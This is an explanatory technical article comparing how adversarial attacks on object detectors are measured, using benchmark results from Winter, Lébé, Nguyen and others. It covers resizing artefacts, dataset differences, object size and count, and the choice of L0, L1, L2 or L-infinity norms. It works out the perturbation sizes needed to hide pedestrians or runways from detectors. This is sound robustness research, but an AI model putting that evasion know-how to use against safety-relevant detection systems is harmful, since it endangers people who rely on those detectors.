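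Running the attack for longer doesn't make up for ignoring the preprocessing. For another attack, QEBA, the norm stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored the preprocessing never got as low as the version that accounted for it.

To account for the resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues first ran the attack at the network's input size. They then calculated the smallest change to the original image that would produce the attacked input after shrinking. Shrinking is a linear operation, so it amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix M. If δ is the perturbation at the network's input, the smallest matching perturbation of the original is M⁺δ, where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M.

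The weights used in shrinking determine how much larger the original perturbation has to be. Suppose each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of separate pixels in the large one, with weights w. Changing the small pixel by 1 then requires a perturbation of the large image with a norm of at least 1/‖w‖₂:

- If the method copies a single pixel, the weight is 1 and so is the required norm.
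- If it averages four pixels equally, the weights have a norm of √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, so the required norm is 2.
- If it averages all the pixels in an s × s block, the required norm is s.

The rule that the norm grows by s therefore describes the smallest perturbation only in the last case. The averages of 3.7, 4.5 and 6.0 all come from 1024 × 1024 images and the same classifier. Because N is the same for all three, no correction based on N could make them equal.

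Even these figures may be above the true minimum. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the attack minimises the norm at the network's input, and the smallest perturbation there does not necessarily lead to the smallest one in the original image. For an evasion budget, measuring on the original image seems the better default, since that is what a camera or a user supplies. A norm measured at the network's input describes the network more directly.

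*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that earlier studies often fed altered images straight into the model under attack, without its usual resizing and cropping. In its experiments, restoring these steps made the models appear less vulnerable.

### When resizing adds to the norm

Resizing an image and then restoring its original size usually changes it, even without an attack. For example, halving the width and height of a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels by averaging turns it uniformly grey, and enlarging it again doesn't bring the pattern back. Every value has changed by 0.5, which gives an L2 norm of 433 on a 500 × 500 image. The same resizing would barely change an image of a clear sky.

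This error seems to account for a large part of one result in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. OSFD, an attack that distorts the features a detector relies on, resizes the image as it runs. Winter and colleagues report the perturbation's L-infinity norm at the attack's own image size, as 7 grey levels. For the L2 norm, they first resized the altered images back to their original dimensions, and the average was 8,256 on the 0 to 255 scale.

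One perturbation can't have both the reported L2 norm and a largest change of 7 grey levels. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 colour values. Changing every value by 7 grey levels would give an L2 norm of at most 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. The reported norm corresponds to an RMS change of at least 9.5 grey levels, and the RMS change can't exceed the largest change.

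The difference between the final image and the original is the sum of the attack's perturbation after resizing and the error that resizing would cause in a clean image. After bilinear interpolation, the perturbation changes no value by more than 7 grey levels, so its norm is at most about 6,060. The whole difference has an average norm of 8,256, so the resizing error must average at least 8,256 − 6,060, or roughly 2,200. If the two are unrelated, the squares of their norms add, and the resizing error is more like √(8,256² − 6,060²), or 5,600. Rounding to whole grey levels would account for only about 250.

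The spread of OSFD's L2 norms also suggests that they include resizing error, which varies widely between photographs because it depends on how much fine detail they contain. The norms have a standard deviation of 3,090, or 37% of the average, although the attack always reached the same L-infinity norm. For EBAD, with a limit of 10 grey levels, the standard deviation is only 9% of the average.

The benchmark doesn't give the size at which OSFD ran, so the resizing error can't be calculated exactly. A misalignment of even a fraction of a pixel between the two resizing steps would also produce large differences along edges. Experimenters can separate the resizing error from the attack's perturbation by resizing the clean image in the same way and subtracting the result from the altered image. If the detector misses objects in the resized clean image, they can exclude those objects from the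 evasion curve.

### When resizing removes the attack

Winter and colleagues also tried AFOG against DETR, with an L-infinity limit of 30 grey levels. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3% on clean images to 13.2% on attacked images at the size AFOG used, but recovered to 66.6% after the team resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. Resizing reversed about four-fifths of the drop in mAP, and the team left AFOG out of the main benchmark.

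Fine detail in the perturbation is the likely reason. DETR's usual settings enlarge a 500 × 375 photograph to about 1,067 × 800, a factor of 2.13. If an attack alters the enlarged image and the result is then shrunk by a factor s, averaging the pixels in each block, a smooth perturbation keeps the same change per value and its norm falls by a factor of s. If the changes are independent from pixel to pixel, averaging also divides the typical change by s, so the norm falls by a factor of s², here about 4.5. The detector enlarges the image again before processing it, but this doesn't restore the lost detail.

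The result at the attacked size is still valid for an attacker who can submit the enlarged image. But the perturbation's L2 norm measures the distance from an enlarged copy of the photograph, since images of different sizes can't be subtracted. An attacker who has to keep the original dimensions needs a perturbation that still works after resizing, and may need a larger one, so this case has a separate evasion budget.

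### A nominal limit of 70 and a measured norm of 38

Phantom Sponges has an L2 limit of 70 in the benchmark, but its measured norm is 9,746 grey levels, or 38 on the 0 to 1 scale. Resizing may also explain most of this gap.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the attack, describes the limit as the radius of a hypersphere but doesn't give the pixel scale. Its results also suggest a 0 to 1 scale. On a 640 × 640 image, a norm of 70 is an RMS change of 16 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only 0.06 if they run from 0 to 255. The paper describes larger limits as more noticeable to the human eye, and nobody could see a change of 0.06 grey levels.

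The paper mentions 640 × 640 only as an example of an input size, for which YOLO produces 25,200 candidate boxes. In one test, the attack got about 19,200 boxes past the confidence threshold. The same kind of detector produces only 10,647 candidates at 416 × 416, so the test images must have been larger than that, and 640 × 640 would be large enough.

If the benchmark also built the perturbation at 640 × 640 and then resized it to a typical VOC photograph of 500 × 375, a smooth perturbation's norm would fall from 70 to:

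70 × √(562,500 / 1,228,800) ≈ 47

The loss of fine detail and the clipping of values at black and white could plausibly explain the rest of the drop to 38. The RMS change differs much less than the norm does. It is 16 grey levels at the nominal limit and about 13 for the measured norm on a 500 × 375 image.

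## Does a budget measured on one dataset hold on another?

The same attack with the same L2 limit can do far more damage on one dataset than on another, even when the pixel scale and image size are identical. Lébé and colleagues trained a standard SSD detector on KITTI's driving scenes and another on LARD's runway images, with every image resized to 1024 × 1024. They attacked both with an L2 limit of 1.0, aiming to make the box positions wrong. The detector's mAP@50 fell from 79.8 to 27.5 on KITTI and from 95.1 to 1.6 on LARD.

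They ran six attacks in all. Two use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the most harmful direction and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. One PGD attack targets the class scores and the other the box positions. DAG pushes boxes towards wrong classes, and TOG has separate versions for false detections, vanishing objects and wrong labels. Each attack ran for 40 to 100 iterations, enough for the perturbation to reach the limit. These are the mAP@50 scores of the standard SSD:

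| Attack | Pascal VOC, limit 3.0 | KITTI, limit 1.0 | LARD, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 79.8 | 95.1 |
| PGD on class scores | 1.8 | 22.9 | 2.6 |
| PGD on box positions | 2.6 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 20.9 | – |
| TOG, false detections | 1.9 | 21.1 | 4.3 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 32.7 | 16.0 |
| TOG, wrong labels | 1.2 | 34.8 | – |

The gap is much narrower for the vanishing attack, which matters most for evasion. With a limit of 1.0, SSD kept 41% of its clean score on KITTI and 17% on LARD. With a limit of 3.0, its score on KITTI fell to 1.6, so matching the LARD damage on KITTI would take a limit between 1.0 and 3.0. The gap is wider for the attack on box positions. Even at 3.0, SSD scored 7.0 on KITTI, more than it scored on LARD at 1.0.

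Resizing probably accounts for a little of the difference. KITTI photographs are about 1,242 × 375 pixels, so stretching them to 1024 × 1024 multiplies the L2 norm of a smooth perturbation by about 1.5. A limit of 1.0 at the detector's input then corresponds to about 0.67 on the original photograph. LARD's images are already 1024 × 1024, so the limit is the same on the original image.

### Pascal VOC and the larger limit

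The Pascal VOC column has the lowest scores, but they don't show that objects in VOC are easier to hide. The L2 limit on VOC is three times as large as on KITTI, and VOC images are only 300 × 300. Together, these differences make the RMS change about ten times as large on VOC.

The KITTI results at 3.0 allow a fairer comparison, at least in L2 terms. The vanishing attack left SSD with 1.6 on KITTI and 2.2 on VOC, although the RMS change was 3.4 times as large on VOC. These similar scores are consistent with the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the L2 norm needs no correction for image size. But the two datasets also differ in their objects and their trained detectors, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

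Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like Pascal VOC. They base this mainly on the loss of clean accuracy in their most robust detector, LipSSD, which scored 22.1 points below SSD on clean VOC images but only 3.0 points below on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD.

### A limit on the detector's sensitivity

LipSSD limits how much the network's class scores can change when the image changes. A network g is L-Lipschitz if, for every image x and perturbation δ:

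‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

The constants of successive layers multiply, so three layers that can each double a change give L = 8, and layers with a constant of 1 give L = 1 however many there are. Lébé and colleagues keep the constant of nearly every layer at 1 by constraining its weights. They leave one pooling layer with a constant of 3 and don't constrain the final part that predicts box coordinates.

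Suppose hiding an object requires one raw class score to fall by 2. The perturbation must then have a norm of at least 2 if L = 1, or at least 0.67 if L = 3. The constant L is a property of the network, but the required fall in the score depends on the object, so the same network can have different evasion budgets on different datasets.

At a limit of 1.0, the vanishing attack reduced LipSSD's score only from 76.8 to 75.9 on KITTI, but from 94.8 to 47.7 on LARD. SLipSSD, a variant with a looser constraint, did slightly better than LipSSD on KITTI, with 76.3, but much worse on LARD, with 24.4.

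The ranking of unconstrained detectors can also change between datasets. Under the vanishing attack, FCOS, another one-stage detector, scored better than SSD on KITTI's driving images (57.5 to 32.7) but worse on LARD's runway images (5.2 to 16.0). The two FCOS versions differed slightly, because the team removed the parts that detect larger objects when training on LARD. Still, someone who used the driving results to choose a detector for runways could have picked the one that was easier to attack.

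Training on attacked images also changes how much perturbation a detector tolerates. At a limit of 5.0 on Pascal VOC, the vanishing attack left the ordinary SSD with a score of 0.9. After training on images attacked with a limit of 1.0, SSD scored 33.1 and SLipSSD 34.7. A published budget is therefore specific to the trained weights as much as to the dataset or the detector's design.

### Small objects

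LARD's images usually contain one or a few very small runways. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes views from 280 to 6,000 metres before the start of the runway. Equal numbers of views come from three stretches of the approach, two of them entirely beyond 2,500 metres.

We can estimate how large the runways appear. Assume a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, seen straight on from a 3-degree approach with the dataset's 60-degree field of view. The simplest way to hide it would be to paint it over with the colour of its surroundings. If the runway covers n colour values and their typical difference from the background is c, this takes an L2 norm of c√n:

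| Distance | Size of the box (pixels) | Norm to paint it over, faint runway (c = 0.05) | Norm to paint it over, clear runway (c = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 7 × 16 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 2,500 m | 16 × 28 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 280 m | 143 × 89 | 7.2 | 28.7 |

At a limit of 1.0, an attacker could erase a faint runway 6 kilometres away. An optimised attack should need a smaller norm than erasing the object does, since it only has to mislead the detector. But the table shows why an object's size and contrast could both affect the budget, and why the same L2 limit is a much harsher test for some objects than for others.

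Small boxes also make the attack on box positions look more effective. A box fails the IoU test of mAP@50 once it shifts sideways by more than a third of its width, which is less than 3 pixels for the most distant runway and 48 for the nearest. The detector still reports the runway in both cases, so part of LARD's drop to 1.6 may come from slightly misplaced boxes rather than missing ones.

Direct measurements by object size are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues made attacked versions of 5,000 COCO images and tested them on 26 detectors, with a largest change of 10 grey levels per value. They called objects small if they covered less than 32 × 32 pixels and large if they covered more than 96 × 96. These are some of the percentage drops in average precision when they used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 to make the attack:

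| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, larger version | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| RTMDet-X, a newer one-stage detector | 18.9 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 22.4 |

Small objects lost the most on nearly every detector. YOLOv3 was an exception, and the only detector in the table that the team used to make the attack. An attack may therefore affect objects of different sizes more evenly on the detector used to make it than on other detectors.

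Percentage drops can also exaggerate the difference, because detectors usually start with lower scores on small objects. A 5-point fall from 20 to 15 is a 25% drop, while a 9-point fall from 60 to 51 is only a 15% drop.

The results probably understate how fragile small objects are in L2 terms. If every value can change by up to 10 grey levels, the L2 norm of the perturbation can reach 2.2 inside a 32 × 32 box and 6.5 inside a 96 × 96 box. The small objects lost more even though the attacker could change them less. This argument leaves out changes outside the box, which can also affect a detection.

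*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors that work on points measured by laser, sorting objects into three distance ranges up to 50 metres. Most attacks hid distant objects more easily, as expected, since those objects reflect fewer points, but attacks that slightly perturb the points were about equally effective at every distance. These perturbations are the closest counterpart to small pixel changes, so the result is a reason not to treat the size effect as universal. It isn't conclusive for cameras, because moving points in space differs from changing colours.

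### Several objects in one picture

An attack on a whole image has to spread its L2 limit over all the objects in it. Suppose an attacker hides k objects with separate changes that don't overlap, and hiding object i takes a norm of dᵢ. The sum of squares for the whole image is the total of the sums for the individual changes, so the combined norm is:

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²)

Four objects that each need 1.0 cost √4 = 2.0 together. Adding the four norms would give 4.0, which is too high. If the objects differ, the hardest one dominates. Objects that need 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 on their own give these totals when the attacker starts with the easiest:

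| Number hidden | Combined norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 3.54 |

The formula assumes that each change affects only its own object. The norm needed to hide all the objects could be smaller if one change helps hide several, as it might for people standing in a group, but it can't be smaller than the minimum norm that hides the hardest object alone. The norm needed could be larger if hiding one object raises the detector's confidence in its neighbour.

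An attack needs a larger budget on crowded images if it must make every object disappear, but a smaller one if making any single object disappear counts as success. An image with more objects is more likely to contain one that the detector barely detected to begin with.

The average number of objects per image differs considerably between datasets. *Sample selection for efficient image annotation* (2021) reports 30,638 objects in 9,963 images for the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC, or 3.1 per image, and 40,570 objects in 7,481 images for KITTI's training images, or 5.4 per image. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced the COCO dataset, reports 7.7 per image for COCO and fewer than 3 for the 2012 edition of VOC.

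If an attack divides a limit of 1.0 equally among KITTI's 5.4 objects per image, each gets 1/√5.4 = 0.43, while a lone runway in LARD gets the full 1.0. At a limit of 3.0, each KITTI object gets about 1.3, closer to the runway's share. The vanishing attack then leaves SSD with 1.6 on KITTI, compared with 16.0 on LARD at 1.0, so object count alone could explain the gap for vanishing. It doesn't seem to fully explain the gap for the attack on box positions, where KITTI's 7.0 is still above LARD's 1.6. These shares are rough because the KITTI count covers eight classes, while Lébé and colleagues used only three.

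Biton and colleagues avoid most of this problem by attacking a crop around each object. Their result for tiled copies is not evidence about crowded photographs, because every copy carried the same perturbation and they counted its norm only once.

### How close each detection is to disappearing

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, estimate from the unaltered image how large a perturbation would make the detector miss a person it currently detects. They subtract the logarithm of the detection threshold from the logarithm of the person's confidence score, then divide the difference by the fastest rate at which changing the image can reduce it. They also correct for changes in that rate as the perturbation grows.

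For example, suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the steepest rate is 2 per unit of L2 norm. The estimated distance is ln(0.9/0.25)/2 = 0.64 for a person detected at 0.9, but only 0.09 for a person detected at 0.3. If the second person's rate were one-seventh as large, the two would be about equally hard to hide, so confidence alone is not enough to predict the budget.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on YOLOv8s, a small version of a 2023 YOLO detector. They trained one copy on BDD100K's driving scenes and another on EventPed, a set of outdoor pedestrian scenes that includes night views and partly hidden people. Both attacks, PGD and TOG, had an L2 limit of 2.0 and succeeded as soon as one person went undetected. The estimate for the person easiest to hide in each image closely predicted how many steps PGD needed, with a rank correlation of 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. It predicted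 TOG's steps less closely, with correlations of 0.607 and 0.701.

These figures are step counts, not final norms, but the two should be closely related because PGD used a fixed step size of 0.005. Some images took one step and others more than a hundred, so the spread within a dataset can be very large, and a test set's median budget depends heavily on how many borderline detections it contains. The correlation for PGD stayed high among images with exactly one, two or three people, so it didn't simply reflect the number of people.

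EventPed was harder to attack than BDD100K at the same limit, although one might expect the reverse if dark scenes and low contrast always made people easier to hide. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of darkness or contrast, because BDD100K also includes varied lighting and weather, each dataset had its own trained detector, and Xu and colleagues don't compare success rates by brightness or contrast. The painting-over calculation gives a reason to expect contrast to matter, but there is little direct evidence of how much it does.

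High accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee a large margin either. SSD scored 95.1 on clean LARD images and 79.8 on KITTI, yet it was more fragile on LARD. A detector can have high average precision even if a small perturbation would push its confidence scores below the threshold.

### Classes and test images

LARD has one class, the KITTI experiment has three and Pascal VOC has twenty. A detector with a single class has no other label to assign, which is presumably why Lébé and colleagues report no wrong-label attack on LARD. More classes may also make a wrong label easier to produce, because the attacker can choose the one that needs the smallest perturbation.

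The results at a limit of 3.0 fit this idea. The wrong-label attack left SSD with a score of 1.2 on Pascal VOC and 13.4 on KITTI, while the vanishing attack left it with similar scores on both. The number of classes should therefore affect an evasion budget more if a changed label counts as evasion than if the box has to disappear. The mix of objects also matters, because some classes are easier to hide than others, as Teli and Oh found for stop signs.

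Lébé and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen LARD images, because attacking all 52,000 or so at full resolution would have taken too long. With a sample of this size, chance variation should change the result by a few percentage points at most, far too little to explain the difference between 27.5 and 1.6.

The split between training and test images is a more plausible influence. Bougacha and colleagues put about half the airports in LARD's training set and the rest in its test set, so the detector was not trained on any of the test runways. KITTI's photographs come from a limited number of drives. If Lébé and colleagues divided them at random, some test images would show nearly the same scene as a training image. The detector might detect objects in those images with more confidence, which would make them harder to hide.

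LARD's images also come from satellite maps and flight simulators, not from cameras on aircraft, so a budget measured on them may not hold for real landing footage, even of the same runways.

### Does training on the test dataset make objects harder to hide?

Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on COCO and tested it on Pascal VOC. They then trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images) on unattacked VOC images. Its mAP@50 stayed at 75.8 on clean test images but rose from 22.0 to 48.7 under EBAD, an attack that tries to change an object's label. EBAD's largest change was 10 grey levels in both tests.

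They conclude that the extra training reduced the domain gap, the differences between the images a detector learned from and those it has to handle. According to *Microsoft COCO*, only 10% of COCO images contain a single category of object, compared with more than 60% in VOC, and COCO's objects are smaller on average. A detector that has adapted to VOC might separate its classes by wider margins, and an attack would then need a larger perturbation.

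The gain was mostly in classification. Under EBAD, the share of objects that YOLOv3 both found and labelled correctly rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. Its average precision with all classes merged, which doesn't penalize wrong labels, rose only from 64.7 to 65.6. Even if the explanation is right, the extra training did little to keep the detector from missing objects.

A simpler explanation is that the attack images were tailored to the detector as it was before the extra training. EBAD refines its perturbation by repeatedly querying a particular model, here YOLOv3 before that training. Further training changes the network's weights, so the same perturbation may then work less well. Winter and colleagues tested the new detector against "the same set of attacks", which could mean the same images or the same methods run again.

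Some of the other scores suggest that they reused the images. They also trained a version of YOLOv3 on images that EBAD had attacked with a limit of 50 grey levels. This version scored 68.7 on clean test images and 70.0 on test images attacked with a limit of 10. An attack tailored to this version should have lowered its score.

The results for other attacks also favour the simpler explanation. These are YOLOv3's mAP@50 scores before and after the extra training on unattacked VOC images:

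| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD, limit 10 | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| EBAD, limit 30 | 19.3 | 32.7 |
| EBAD, limit 50 | 18.1 | 28.1 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| Phantom Sponges | 63.7 | 63.9 |

OSFD is designed to work on detectors other than the one used to make it, so a change of weights should matter less. The images made on Faster R-CNN are the most useful check because they weren't tailored to YOLOv3 before or after the extra training. If the training had made YOLOv3 more robust in general, its score on these images should have risen clearly, but it rose by only 0.9 points. This doesn't rule out the domain-gap explanation for EBAD, since OSFD mainly disrupts how detectors find objects, while EBAD mainly disrupts how they label them.

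In another test by Winter and colleagues, TOG's vanishing attack transferred poorly between two implementations of YOLOv3. It reduced the score of the implementation it was made for from 78.7 to 17.2, but the same images reduced the other's score only from 75.8 to 66.9. A mismatch between attack and detector can therefore make a larger difference than the whole EBAD gain. The effect would probably be smaller for EBAD, which transfers better than TOG.

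Running EBAD again on the newly trained detector would separate the two explanations. If the score fell back to around 22, the old images had just stopped fitting the detector. If it stayed near 48.7, the extra training had made the detector more robust to this attack. A second control could train YOLOv3 for another 50 epochs on COCO, which would change its weights without bringing it closer to VOC. For an evasion budget, the most direct test would be a minimum-norm attack on the detector before and after the extra training, using only objects that both versions find in the unaltered images.

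## How does L2 differ from other counts of pixel change?

Many papers on object detectors measure a perturbation by its L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, rather than by L2. A few use L0, the number of values that changed. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives all four measures for the earlier example, in which four values on the 0 to 1 scale change by +0.02, −0.04, +0.05 and −0.06.

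| Measure | Definition | In the example | Cases it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 4 | Four changes of 0.01 and four changes of 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.17 | One change of 0.17 and 17 changes of 0.01 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.09 | One change of 0.09 and 81 changes of 0.01 |
| L-infinity | Largest absolute change | 0.06 | One change of 0.06 and a million changes of 0.06 |

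L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Some papers count pixels instead of values, so a pixel that changes in red, green and blue counts once instead of three times. L2 and the other three measures do not depend on where in the image the changes are.

### How tightly one norm limits another

Suppose the largest change to any value is m. The sum of squares includes m², so the L2 norm can't be smaller than m. The sum has N terms, none larger than m², so it can't exceed Nm². Taking square roots gives:

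‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √N × ‖δ‖∞

The two terms on the left are equal if only one value changes, and the two on the right are equal if every value changes by the same amount. For a 416 × 416 colour image, √N is about 720. If an attack can change each value by up to 8 grey levels (0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale), the L2 norm of the perturbation can be anything up to 22.6. If it changes only a tenth of the values, the maximum is √0.1 times as large, or 7.1.

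An L2 limit constrains L-infinity just as little. With a limit of 3, an attack could spread tiny changes over the whole image or turn nine values from black to white (√9 = 3). The second attack would have an L-infinity norm of 255 grey levels. Similarly, L1 is at least as large as L2 and at most √N times as large.

### A small patch and faint noise

Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 50 × 50 patch by 0.5 gives a larger L2 norm than changing every value in a 416 × 416 image by 8 grey levels (8/255), but a smaller L1 norm.

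| Measure | Patch | Noise | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.031 | Patch |
| L2 | 43.3 | 22.6 | Patch |
| L1 | 3,750 | 16,288 | Noise |
| L0 | 7,500 | 519,168 | Noise |

L2 ranks the patch and the noise in the same order as L-infinity here, but it wouldn't if the patch were small enough. A 26 × 26 patch with the same change per value has an L2 norm of 22.5, just below that of the noise, while its L-infinity norm is still 16 times that of the noise.

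Nguyen and colleagues tested several attacks on Faster R-CNN, allowing each up to ten queries. Three of them, TOG, EBAD and CAA, could change each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. CAA changes labels by exploiting which objects tend to appear together. Two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, had no such limit. The team reported PSNR, and the difference in PSNR between two attacks on the same images gives the ratio of their typical L2 norms.

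| Attack | Limit per value | PSNR (decibels) | L2 norm relative to TOG | Drop in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | None | 36.07 | 0.64 | 6% |
| CAA | 10 | 33.26 | 0.88 | 17% |
| TOG, untargeted | 10 | 32.13 | 1.00 | 56% |
| EBAD, two source detectors | 10 | 31.76 | 1.04 | 23% |
| DPAttack | None | 25.57 | 2.13 | 20% |

DPatch could change a value by up to 255 grey levels, but it had the smallest L2 norm because it left most of the image unchanged. DPAttack had the largest norm. DPatch also did little damage, so its small norm doesn't make it an efficient attack. The damage was probably small because DPatch usually needs at least 1,000 iterations.

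### Why an attack built for one norm looks large in another

Suppose an object disappears once its score has fallen by 0.8. Four pixel values affect the score, which falls by 4, 2, 1 and 1 for each unit of change in them. The best perturbation depends on which norm the attacker wants to keep small:

| Norm to keep small | Changes to the four values | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
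| L-infinity | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 4 |
| L2 | 0.145, 0.073, 0.036, 0.036 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.291 | 4 |
| L0 | 0.200, 0, 0, 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |

The first attack changes every value equally, including the two with the least effect. The second changes each value in proportion to its effect, and the third changes only the one with the largest effect.

The differences can be much larger in a real image. Suppose a pedestrian's score depends almost entirely on 5% of the values. An attack with an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels can still change every value by 8, because changing the other 95% doesn't raise the L-infinity norm. At 416 × 416, the L2 norm of this perturbation is 22.6. If the attack changed only the 5% that matter, the L2 norm would be 5.1, and the detector would still miss the pedestrian.

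Three of the four attacks in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues limit L-infinity. This probably explains part of the gap between the benchmark's large L2 norms and the much smaller limits that Lébé and colleagues used. The L2 norms of these three attacks are poor estimates of the L2 budget needed for evasion, because estimating it requires an attack that keeps L2 small.

### DAG and its "perceptibility" score

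DAG, one of the first attacks on detectors, came with its own measure of size. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, define the "perceptibility" of a perturbation as:

p = √((1/K) × (‖r₁‖₂² + ‖r₂‖₂² + … + ‖r_K‖₂²))

Here K is the number of pixels and r_k holds the changes to the three colour values of pixel k, on the 0 to 1 scale. p is the L2 norm divided by √K. Because each pixel has three values, p is √3 times the RMS change.

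Xie and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC. The versions use one of two networks, ZFNet or VGG-16, and different amounts of training data. In this table, the L2 norms assume a 500 × 375 photograph:

| Network and training data | p | L2 norm | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | mAP, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 0.0024 | 1.04 | 58.7 | 3.6 | 58.3 |
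| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.0027 | 1.17 | 61.1 | 2.0 | 60.9 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 0.0015 | 0.65 | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.0017 | 0.74 | 72.1 | 3.4 | 72.0 |

For the last column, they randomly shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns before adding it to the image. Apart from any clipping at black and white, this does not change L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity, but it removes nearly all of the damage. The pattern of the changes matters far more than their size, so a norm is informative only alongside the attack's success.

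### Half the L2 norm, three times the pixels

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, report both L2 and L0. Their attack, FLA, changes only square regions around the points where a detector locates objects. They compared it with DAG:

| Attack | Dataset | L2 score | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Pascal VOC | 0.0030 | Over 99% |
| FLA | Pascal VOC | 0.0059 to 0.0061 | 30% to 32% |
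| FLA | COCO | 0.0060 | 36% to 38% |

The L2 score is again an average per pixel, although it is unclear from the formula whether it combines the three colours in the same way as p. FLA's perturbation is smaller than DAG's by L0 but larger by L2. Its L2 score is about twice DAG's, although Liao and colleagues call it slightly higher.

How the two attacks take their steps probably explains much of this. DAG changes each value in proportion to its effect on the detector's scores, which is efficient in L2 terms. FLA moves every value in its chosen regions by the same amount, as an L-infinity attack would. The comparison isn't exact, because DAG attacked Faster R-CNN and FLA attacked CenterNet, which finds objects by their centre points.

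Liao and colleagues also saved the attacked images as JPEG files. DAG's perturbation, which had half the L2 norm of FLA's, lost most of its effect. It reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 5 without compression, but only from 71 to 60 with it. FLA's perturbation still reduced CenterNet's mAP from 77 to 7 after compression.

ASC, the outline attack by Zhang and colleagues, limits only L0, the number of pixels changed. It doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, so an attack that changes 3% of a person's pixels could have almost any L2 norm below the maximum for that many pixels.

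### An unnamed norm and a correlation score

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, limit their perturbation to 8/255 but write the norm as "l_p" without specifying p. They almost certainly mean L-infinity, because changing a single value in the image by 8 grey levels would use up an L2 limit of 8/255.

Zhou and colleagues don't report L2 norms, but their table of rival attacks includes normalised mean squared error, usually defined as the squared L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. For Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, this error is 0.02 for PGD and 1.34 for TOG, although both have a listed limit of 8. The square root of the ratio is about 8, so TOG's perturbation had roughly eight times the L2 norm of PGD's. Either PGD used at most an eighth of what the limit allows, or TOG exceeded the limit.

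Pham and colleagues avoid norms. They object that L-infinity looks at each pixel separately and doesn't reflect how a change affects the surrounding pattern. Their distortion score is 1 minus the correlation between the original and altered images. If the perturbation averages zero and is unrelated to the picture, the score has a simple link to L2:

distortion = 1 − 1/√(1 + r²)

The ratio r is the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the L2 norm of the image after subtracting its mean. Pham and colleagues report a success rate above 80% against YOLOv8 at a distortion of 10%, which corresponds to r = 0.48. In a photograph whose pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, that is an RMS change of 31 grey levels. A distortion of 10% is therefore a much larger change than it sounds, since EBAD's strongest setting in the benchmark gives an RMS change of about 27 grey levels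 on a 500 × 375 photograph.

### What researchers report

Winter and colleagues list how the papers on 39 detector attacks measure the cost of a perturbation. Some papers use more than one measure:

| Measure | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | 10 |
| L2 | 5 |
| L0 | 2 |
| PSNR or a variant | 4 |
| SSIM or a variant | 4 |
| None listed | 18 |

Sixteen of the 18 attacks without a measure use patches. DAG is one of the other two, even though Xie and colleagues reported its perceptibility.

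The list contains four attacks that alter the whole image and aim only to make objects vanish. Each uses a different measure (L0, L2, L-infinity or PSNR), so nobody can use the published figures to rank the four by the size of perturbation they need to evade detection.

Nguyen and colleagues' list of 23 attacks is similarly mixed, with L-infinity for eight and L2 for four. The two lists also differ on some attacks. Winter and colleagues give only L-infinity for TOG, while Nguyen and colleagues give L0, L2 and L-infinity. For PRFA, an attack that uses faint rectangular patches, Winter and colleagues give no measure, and Nguyen and colleagues give an Lp norm without a value for p.

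### One symbol, several limits

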